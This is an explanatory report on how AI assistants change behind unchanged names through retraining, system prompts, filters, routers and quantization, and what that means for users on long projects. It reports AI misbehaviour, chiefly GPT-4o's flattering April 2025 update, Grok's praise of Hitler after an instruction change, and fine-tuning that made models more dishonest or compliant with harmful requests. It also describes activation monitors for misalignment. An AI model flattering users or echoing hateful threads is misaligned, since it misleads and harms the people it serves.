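# When an AI model changes during a long project: silent updates, their effects on users, and what labs owe them

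## How an assistant can change while its name stays the same

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek's chatbot run on their providers' computers, and people reach them through an app, a website or a programming interface. Each is built around a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. The provider can retrain that model, replace it or alter the software around it, often without changing the assistant's name. Someone who asks a single question will hardly notice, but someone who has worked with the same assistant for months may find that its answers have a different tone or that it refuses requests it used to accept.

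A novelist seven months into a book with a chat assistant relies on four things. The first is the model's habits, such as how long its sentences run, how bluntly it criticises a weak scene and how much violence it will write. The second is the provider's software, which gives the model its instructions and screens what goes in and out. The third is stored context, meaning the chapter files, old conversations and saved notes from which the app supplies the model with the characters' names and histories. The fourth is what the novelist has learned about prompting by trial and error, such as which phrasings produce a usable draft. The provider controls the first two and stores much of the third. A change to any of these can reduce behavioural continuity, which is the degree to which an assistant keeps responding in the ways a user has come to rely on. If the model is replaced, the novelist may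 also have to learn how to prompt the new one from scratch.

### The layers between the user and the model

The 13 November 2026 entry in DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists web search, file input, link reading, voice and safety checks as parts that work with the model to produce the conversation app users know. The provider can change each part separately.

The innermost layer is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Retraining changes them. Much of it happens in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from text, which shapes its manner, helpfulness and refusals. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek replaced the model behind the API name deepseek-v4-flash. The new model had the same architecture and size as the old one and differed only in its post-training. A change at this layer can affect all of the model's output at once. It can alter the rhythm of the prose, make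 the model praise more or less readily, and change the results of prompts that the novelist has polished for months.

The provider can also change the system prompt, the instructions it places before the user's words in every conversation. A new line there can shorten every answer or make the model more cautious about one subject without changing the weights. To the user, the model seems to be following a new rule. For example, its drafts are as good as before, but each one now ends with an offer to revise it.

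Safety classifiers are separate models that screen messages or answers and can block or redirect them. A stricter classifier leaves most of the book unaffected but blocks particular scenes, so an interrogation chapter that went through in March gets a stock refusal in October. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found in Anthropic's documentation that the company redeployed its model Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights.

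Retrieval and memory give the model information that is not in its weights. Retrieval software searches files, web pages or old conversations for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, and a memory feature does the same with saved notes about the user. When either one changes, the assistant keeps its writing style but gets details of the project wrong. In a novel, for example, it might give the heroine's sister a new name or bring back a subplot that the novelist dropped in chapter four.

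A router is software that selects which model answers a given message. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's router can send a message to the "Instant" model, which answers without reasoning first. If the provider adjusts the routing rules, quality and tone may vary between messages in the same conversation. The outermost layer is the app, including its menus, default settings and upload limits. Changes there are usually the easiest to see, because a button has moved or an option has gone.

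The serving infrastructure, which runs the model, sits underneath all of these. Some changes to it affect only speed. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and stated that the weights were the same, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Other changes affect the model's answers. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read pictures, and advised customers who relied on images to rerun their tests.

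These symptoms overlap, so users can't reliably diagnose their cause. A refusal, for example, can come from the weights, the system prompt or a classifier. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), a study of how software teams can cope with provider updates, concludes that outsiders struggle to tell new weights from a revised safety policy, a change in the serving system or chance.

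### Snapshots, aliases and pinning

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model. An alias is a model name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. Pinning means choosing a specific snapshot, so the weights should stay the same.

The difference between an alias and a full dated name matters most when the alias moves to a new model. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI pointed gpt-realtime-mini, the alias for a voice model, at a snapshot dated 15 December 2025. It told developers they could still call the older snapshot as gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06. Programs that used the alias switched to the new snapshot, while those that used the full dated name kept the model they had.

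A model's name is a poor guide to whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or can be pointed to a different model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot although it carries no date, whereas claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. Facchini reports that since 8 October 2026 Google has redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, even though the original name appears to specify one exact version.

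Even a pinned model can change in behaviour. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but the promise excludes the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the software that picks each word from the model's predictions). Anthropic warns that updates to these occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. According to Facchini, OpenAI acknowledges that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter the output of the same model. Facchini calls this version drift, in which the name still refers to the same model but the provider delivers it differently. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. A pinned snapshot protects users from replacement until the provider retires it, but does not protect them from version drift.

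### Ten releases under the name deepseek-chat

DeepSeek's API offers the clearest record of models changing behind an alias. In *Silent Updates*, a survey of what providers disclose after launch, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) counted ten documented releases under the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months. The dates and descriptions below come from DeepSeek's log.

| Date | Model behind "deepseek-chat" | What DeepSeek reported |
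|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Better at following instructions |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Better reasoning and role-playing |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merger of the chat and coding models |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Gains in mathematics, coding and writing |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | New model, same API |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Chinese prose closer to the style of its R1 model |
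| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model with thinking and non-thinking modes |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Non-thinking mode of the new version |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Non-thinking mode of the new version |

Releases came between seven days and about five months apart. A writing tool that called deepseek-chat for seven months from 1 June 2025 would have used five different models. DeepSeek presented nearly all of these changes as improvements, and its benchmark scores rose. But several of them affected qualities a novelist relies on. A model whose Chinese prose has moved closer to R1's style may write better but match the first half of a manuscript less well.

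The practice continues under newer names. On 17 October 2026 DeepSeek moved deepseek-flash to an updated model, and its app and website with it.

### Why API users can often pin and app users usually cannot

How precisely a user can specify a model depends on who writes the request. A developer or researcher who calls a model through the API (the programming interface) names the model in each request, and can name a specific snapshot if the provider offers one. In a chat app, the provider's software writes the request. The user sees at most a family name in a menu, and Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers with both an API and a chat app disclosed which dated snapshot the app was running. When Chishti and colleagues tested Claude models through the web interface, they had no fixed version identifier and could record only the displayed model name and the time.

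Moving to the API does not always let a user keep the same model either. OpenAI offers developers an alias, chat-latest, which points to the latest model in ChatGPT for paying subscribers. OpenAI listed six releases or updates under that name between 5 May and 24 November 2026, and recommends other models for production use. Its documentation page for *chat-latest* describes snapshots as a way for developers to lock in a version so that behaviour stays consistent, but lists only chat-latest itself. A novelist who moved to the API to keep the current ChatGPT model would find no dated version of it under that name.

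### What counts as a silent update

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that "materially affects user-facing behavior without corresponding public disclosure". For scoring, they use a stricter test that requires the disclosure to link the change to a specific named version and an effective date. A note that promises a friendlier assistant but gives neither would not count as disclosure.

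They sort changes into three categories:

- Model-layer changes alter the weights, through post-training, distillation (training one model to imitate another) or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves computing power).
- System-layer changes alter what surrounds the model: system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing, and the amount of computation the provider allows per answer.
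- Surface-layer changes cover differences between the chat app and the API, and the substitution of one model for another in the middle of a session.

Any of the three can be silent. An undisclosed change to a classifier counts even when the weights have not moved.

The word "materially" leaves room for dispute. On 10 February 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API to give it a more measured tone, without changing its name. The Decoder quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as calling the update "Not a huge change". That is fair for most users, but perhaps not for one whose narrator depends on the model's tone. OpenAI announced the update publicly and dated it, so it was hardly silent in the ordinary sense. But the API entry for that day mentions only "the latest model currently used in ChatGPT" and gives no snapshot, so it is arguable whether the update was silent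 under the stricter test.

Disclosing a change is also different from warning users before it happens. DeepSeek's history includes an example of each combination of disclosure and warning that matters to users.

A lab can change an assistant without announcing it to the public. From 11 February 2026, DeepSeek tested a new model in its app and website while the API stayed on V3.2. The news came from an official assistant in a developers' chat group, according to AAStocks' *DeepSeek Testing New Long-Text Model Structure With Unchanged API Service*. ChinaTalk had still seen no official announcement when it published *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026) a week later, though users had noticed that the chatbot described itself differently and wrote in snappy parallel phrases. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the chatbot's context window, the amount of text it can handle at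 once, had grown from 128,000 to 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for book-length passages. A novelist might have welcomed the longer window but would have had no notice explaining why the chatbot's writing style had changed.

The ten deepseek-chat releases belong to a second group, changes that a provider announces as they take effect. They were not silent, since the log lists each version and its date. But it gives no advance notice, so developers could not prepare for a change, though they could trace a difference to it afterward.

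The third is a change with notice. On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek announced that the name deepseek-chat would stop working on 24 July, which gave users three months to finish work or test a successor. In the same log entry, DeepSeek said that deepseek-chat now pointed to V4-Flash. Users had no earlier warning in the log that the model would change that day.

### Why the same model gives different answers

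An unchanged model can produce different text from the same prompt. A language model gives each possible next token a score, *z*. The software then gives each token a probability proportional to *e*^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "The harbour was" the word "quiet" scores 2, "empty" scores 1 and all other words score too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "quiet" 73% of the time and "empty" 27%. At 0.5, it writes "quiet" 88% of the time and "empty" 12%. The model predicts each new word from the text so far, including the words it has already written, so two drafts that first differ at the fourth word can end up as quite different scenes.

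At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which should in theory make the answers identical, but in practice they still vary, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that fixed weights define one fixed set of probabilities, but real computers round their numbers, and a server may process one user's prompt in a batch with many others. According to a passage from the Thinking Machines work quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the main cause is that batch size varies with the load on the server. A different batch size can change the rounding in the last digits of a score, which is enough to swap two tokens with nearly equal scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, describes the variation left at temperature 0 as confined to the few near-ties.

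Many users cannot control the temperature. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom value, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 accepts one but ignores it. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, two identical requests to R1 at temperature 0 produced the same correct answer with differently worded derivations. Abraham and Bucknall point out that a temperature of 0 reduces variation within one snapshot but cannot guarantee that the same snapshot will be available next month.

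One strange answer is weak evidence of an update. Chishti and colleagues ran each of their prompts three to five times and saw some responses pass every check in one run and fail in another. They also found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they read as a hint of a silent infrastructure change. The variation they had already seen between runs could also explain that result. To tell the two apart, a tester needs many answers from each date and a statistical test that accounts for how much the model's answers vary when nothing has changed.

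## How retraining changes a model's personality

Providers usually use post-training to change a chat model's manner between major launches. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company retrains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

### How a provider makes an update

An update starts from a model that has already learned from text. Developers first fine-tune it on example answers written by people or existing models, which makes similar answers more likely. The model learns the style of the examples as well as their content. If many examples open with a compliment, the model will tend to do the same, even if the developers chose them for their accuracy.

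Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes several answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals. At OpenAI these cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. In simplified form, the total score is *R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …, where each *r* is one signal's score and each *w* is the weight developers give it.

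A small change in the weights of the reward signals used in training can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose a novelist submits a weak chapter and the model drafts a frank reply and a flattering one. A quality signal gives the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on user ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The frank reply scores higher on quality alone. If developers add the user signal at half weight, the flattering reply scores 1.05 and the frank one 1.0, so training pushes the model toward flattery even though no one intended that.

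OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model. Shifts in tone that were too slight to notice in any one adjustment can add up at this point. The combined model then goes through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations score its answers to fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Experienced staff talk to it at length, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks".
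- Safety tests, which can block a launch, look mainly for harm that a malicious user could cause.
- In a small live trial, or A/B test, some users get the new model, and OpenAI compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

A change in manner can pass all four tests if none of them measures it. If users enjoy the change at first, it may even improve the results of the live trial.

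### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

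OpenAI called this an early assessment. It reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up signal contributed to the flattery. It also saw cases in which memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory generally did so.

The offline results looked good, and users in the live trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they raised concerns about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk internally for some time, but no release test measured it. The company launched the model despite the testers' concerns because trial users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

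The live trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal. OpenAI said in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. This matters in a long project. A novelist may give a thumbs-up to praise for chapter three and regret it months later, when an editor reads the manuscript.

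By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT every day that week could have worked with the old model, the new one, and the new one with a revised system prompt before the old one returned.

The rollback may have left some of the sycophancy in place, because OpenAI withdrew only the latest update and the one before it may have contributed too. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* quotes a post in which Altman said that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying".

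OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the live trial looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try an update early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its earlier account, OpenAI promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities.

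### What OpenAI told users about each GPT-4o update

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between its launch in May 2024 and early May 2025, but did not say which five. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six general updates to GPT-4o in that period.

| Date of note | How OpenAI described the update |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | Users tend to prefer it; OpenAI could not say exactly how the answers differed |
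| 3 September 2024 | Better use of uploaded files and memory |
| 20 November 2024 | More natural writing, better suited to its audience |
| 29 January 2025 | Newer knowledge, better image analysis and science, more emoji |
| 27 March 2025 | More intuitive and creative, better at following instructions, slightly more concise, fewer emoji |
| 25 April 2025 | Better at choosing what to remember and at science; "more proactive" in conversation |

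The September entry has the least to do with personality, so it may be the one OpenAI left out. The notes appeared about seven weeks apart on average. A novelist who worked with GPT-4o throughout would have seen OpenAI announce more emoji in January and fewer in March.

Users did not always hear about an update when it arrived. In August 2024, VentureBeat reported an OpenAI post saying that a new GPT-4o model had been in ChatGPT "since last week", so the change had gone unannounced for several days. The first notice of the March 2025 update was a single post on X, which Willison (2025) called a frustrating way to announce a new model.

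OpenAI gave users no advance warning of the April update. It later said that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. But it did publish a release note on 25 April, and Neowin (2025) quotes Altman's post that day saying the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users could find out that the model had changed, but neither message mentioned the new reward signal or warned that the model might agree with them more.

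### Why a narrow change can spread

Training aimed at one kind of conversation can affect others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually well-documented example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality that produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal for that personality scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them.

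OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion when they were absent. Reusing a model's own answers in later fine-tuning can reinforce such a habit, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and removed the reward, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

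One explanation for this kind of spread is the persona selection model, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises. The idea is that a language model learns from text to imitate many characters, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, training the model to flatter people who ask for legal advice could make the Assistant more flattering in general.

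Experiments on sycophancy fit this idea. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions, then tested them on other subjects, such as finance and sport. They compared *p*, the share of sycophantic answers on the trained subject, with *q*, the share on an untrained one, by fitting a line:

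Φ⁻¹(*q*) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For sycophancy, α was close to 0 and β close to 1, so *q* was roughly equal to *p*. A model that flattered users in 60% of its legal answers would flatter them in about 60% of its financial answers. Gentler training reduced the flattery everywhere but did not confine it to the trained subject. Restricting training to the model's later layers limited the spread of unsafe advice but made little difference to sycophancy. These models learned from answers written to be sycophantic, so the results don't show how far sycophancy would spread from a weaker influence, such as user ratings.

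Training can also shift traits other than the one it targets. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used prompts, examples, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to change one of 24 traits at a time in three models. In the 237 successful runs, the other traits moved on average about a quarter as much as the target. Fine-tuning for cooperation, for example, made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The two training methods also produced different side effects for the same target, which Hunter and colleagues regard as a challenge to the strong form of the persona explanation.

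The effects of retraining also depend on the model's earlier training. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) found that earlier training on documents can link two behaviours, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. Developers can sometimes limit how far a trained trait spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites studies in which describing a trait in the training prompts made that trait less likely to appear elsewhere.

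Developers can't reliably foresee side effects by reading the training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 generated datasets that resembled ordinary training data but changed a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. In a test on 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86%. But in Hunter and colleagues' harder task of forecasting shifts across all 24 traits, Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the results, where 1 would be perfect. Side effects also occur in commercial models. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a business-skills dataset had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic used that finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

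### Measuring traits inside a model

A provider can also check a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for a shift in personality. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did this for seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and confidence. They instructed a model to show each trait and, separately, to show its opposite, and recorded the average activations in each case. They then scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a direction *d* for the trait.

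They then fine-tuned the model and stopped every ten training steps to run 115 neutral prompts through it. If *h*₀ is the average activation before training and *h*₁ is the average at a later check, the shift in the trait is (*h*₁ − *h*₀) · *d*. A positive number means the model has moved toward the trait.

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that uses all seven shifts to predict whether fine-tuning has made a model broadly harmful. On datasets not used to build it, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Harmless training also moved the traits. In two of the four main models, training on mathematics problems pushed the activations in almost the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, though not as far. A provider that saw a trait move would therefore still have to test the model's answers. The seven traits also leave out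 much that a novelist would notice, such as sentence rhythm.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) warns that even routine retraining can shift a model's behaviour. Kaplan also points out that only people with access to a model's internals can take these measurements.

### Deliberate changes of tone since GPT-4o

OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT's tone on purpose several times and told users about it. When some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, Altman promised a personality that would be warmer "but not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to Beebom's *OpenAI to Improve ChatGPT 5’s Personality After User Backlash*. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), published on 12 November, introduced an everyday model that the company described as warmer. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that users could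 also choose new preset tones, such as "Professional" and "Candid".

OpenAI continued these adjustments in 2026. On 22 January it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing the model's system prompt, and the February update described earlier made the model more measured. On 3 March OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer caveats. On 28 May it promised fewer long or bullet-heavy answers from GPT-5.5 Instant.

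The update of 16 March addressed a complaint about the teasers GPT-5.3 Instant had been adding to the end of its answers, such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) compared them to clickbait designed to keep people in the conversation. Its reporter had already published instructions that users could add to their settings to stop the teasers, and noticed a difference the day after the update. OpenAI named the model and the date in its note but did not say whether it had retrained the model or changed the model's instructions.

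OpenAI described each of these 2026 changes in its *Model Release Notes* as it took effect, without advance warning. On 24 June, Mirchandani (2026) reported in *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* that the model had become more conversational. Four days later, Barlow (2026) reported in *I tried ChatGPT after OpenAI's quiet GPT-5.5 update* that ChatGPT had stopped taking prompts so literally. But the *Model Release Notes* have no entry for June, though OpenAI may have announced the update elsewhere. When GPT-6 reached ChatGPT's chat tab on 7 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described its interactive displays and its ability to start answering while still thinking, but not its tone.

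### When a welcome correction interrupts a project

A change that most users welcome can still disrupt the work of people who were used to the old personality. In *Personality checkpointing*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a warm, talkative version of ChatGPT as especially good for collaborative projects. The user admits that it may have been too friendly for some people, but misses it and offers to pay more for a way to save a favourite version. The user doesn't name the version, so the post can't be tied to a particular update.

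Live trials measure what people prefer on average, so they are not designed to protect users whose preferences differ. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A correction to the model's personality that displeased only 1% of them would have displeased 5 million people.

A change in a model's manner can also cause problems for people who disliked the old one. Suppose a novelist had responded to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 by telling it to criticise every chapter harshly. After the rollback, the same instruction could have produced harsher criticism than the novelist wanted. Users who have done more to compensate for a model's faults may have more to undo when the provider fixes those faults.

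A manner that lasts for months is harder to remove without disrupting someone's work, which is a reason to correct faults quickly. The flattering update was fully in place for only a few days, so few people could have built a long project around it, and the rollback restored the model that existing projects had been using.

Preset tones let users choose a style, but the provider can still change the underlying model or withdraw the tone. People who had chosen the Nerdy tone for a project lost it in March 2026, even if they had no objection to the goblins.

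## Changes made around the model: filters, routing, instructions and faults

Changes to filters, routing, instructions and servers need no retraining, and most can take effect at the user's next message, even halfway through a conversation.

### Filters and dark fiction

A safety classifier scores a message, a draft answer or both for each kind of harm it covers, such as violence or self-harm. The provider sets a threshold, and its software blocks or redirects anything that scores higher, so lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter. The user sees a refusal or a more guarded answer, but not the score.

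Dark fiction is difficult for such a filter because a character's farewell letter can look much like a real one. Suppose a novelist has spent months using the assistant to plan a book in which the narrator's brother kills himself. The provider then lowers the filter's threshold for blocking self-harm content, and the novelist asks for the brother's letter and gets a refusal. The novelist may think the model has become more cautious, even if the filter blocked the request before the model received it.

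Even an accurate filter will probably interrupt a long project. If it has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless message, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 such messages is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Filters also differ between services that offer the same model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter. Providers also revise their filters. Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions when it launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A filter can end an entire type of conversation, as happened to users of the companion app Replika in 2023.

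### How ChatGPT switches models within a conversation

The provider's software can pass a message to a different model instead of blocking it. This is easy to do because a chat model does not remember the conversation. The app sends the model the earlier exchange with each new message, and it can send the same text to another model. The second model then continues from the first model's replies. If the next message goes back to the first model, that model also receives the second model's answer, which may affect the tone of its reply.

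OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) gives the example of a user who shows signs of "acute distress".

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a critical account by a user, dates users' discovery of the switching to 27 September, when a post on X reported that ChatGPT was diverting messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. In a response that Willison (2025) quoted on 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had started testing a router for "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the router chose a model separately for each message, that any switch was temporary,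 and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

The Decoder pointed out that this covered much more than acute distress. OpenAI had warned users more than three weeks earlier about routing in a crisis, but it described the wider category only after users had found the switch. That category could include most of a novel about grief. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* reported that the model can switch without the user noticing, so Turley's offer to name the model helps only people who already suspect a change.

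The safety case for the router was serious. OpenAI's tests had found that reasoning models followed its safety rules more consistently and were harder to trick. Many of the complaints concerned GPT-4o, whose agreeable manner had contributed to some users' delusions, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. Someone in a crisis may not think to choose a safer model, so requiring users' permission before routing them could fail the people who most needed it.

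Critics thought OpenAI had been too cautious, and some accused it of treating adults like children. Less than two weeks before the discovery, Altman had promised to "treat our adult users like adults". OpenAI gave itself 120 days to improve the system. Neither the September announcement nor Turley's statement included a figure for how often the router misclassified fiction or ordinary sadness as distress, so it is hard to judge how much users lost in exchange for the added safety.

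OpenAI soon changed where it sent the messages. In an October 2025 document on user safety, OpenAI (2025) said that sensitive parts of a conversation would go to GPT-5 Instant, which could respond faster, if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning. The argument that reasoning models are safer did not apply to those users, although OpenAI said that mental health experts had guided the change. ChatGPT has since moved to newer models, and it is unclear how it routed sensitive messages in late 2026.

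Developers can't check for such switches through the API either. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied includes routing information in its API responses.

### Altered instructions in Grok

A system prompt is ordinary text, so a provider can edit it in minutes. The model receives the new version with the next request, and the user usually sees only the changed answers. Changes to the instructions for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, affected users three times in 2025.

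In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and saw in its reasoning that it had instructions to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. An xAI engineer said an employee had made the change and that the company reversed it as soon as users pointed it out (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). In May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. According to CNBC Africa, it promised to publish its system prompts so the public could review every change, to stop staff from editing them without review, and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

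The third incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when an xAI software update restored old instructions. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI disabled Grok after the update had been live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI tested the instructions and identified three as responsible: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. None was an instruction to be antisemitic, but together they led Grok to join in when a thread was already hateful.

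Czopek notes that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But Willison found that the line about offending people, which Grok was also using, did not appear in the prompt history xAI had published. xAI was updating that history by hand. Less than two months earlier, it had promised to let the public review every change.

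### Which labs publish their system prompts

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude chat app in an archive that goes back to July 2024. xAI's GitHub page still listed a public collection of Grok prompts in September 2026, although Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab to publish system prompts for its chat systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed nothing about the prompts for their leading models.

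The archive lets users trace some changes they would otherwise have to guess at. On 19 November 2025, Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both already released. The passage told Claude that it need not apologise to abusive users and could insist on kindness (Willison, 2025). A novelist rehearsing a bully's lines with Claude might have found it less willing to take the abuse after that date. A new paragraph in the prompt for Fable 5.1 tells Claude not to give guidance on making illegal drugs. Earlier prompts also covered illegal substances, but the new wording could affect a crime novel with scenes in a drug laboratory.

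A prompt can supply facts as well as rules. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about the US export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models in June 2026. Those events happened after the model's training data ended, so the notice was its only source of information about them.

Anthropic's archive leaves out the descriptions of tools, such as web search, that Claude also receives. When Willison asked Claude in September 2026 about a rule missing from the published text, Claude replied that its instructions also included unpublished sections on memory, past chats and creating files. A change to one of those sections could alter a long project without appearing in the archive.

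### Quantization

Quantization, the storing of weights at lower precision, makes a large model cheaper to run. In a simple version, the software rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step *s*:

*ŵ* = *s* × round(*w*/*s*)

A weight of 0.537 rounds to 0.54 with a step of 0.01 and to 0.5 with a step of 0.1. Larger steps need fewer bits per weight. A model with 120 billion weights takes up about 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version can run on fewer chips.

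Quantization rounds the model's stored weights. Each rounding error is tiny, but together the errors shift the model's scores for the next word, which can be enough to reverse a near-tie. The user still sees the same model name, and the provider could still say in good faith that it was serving the same model.

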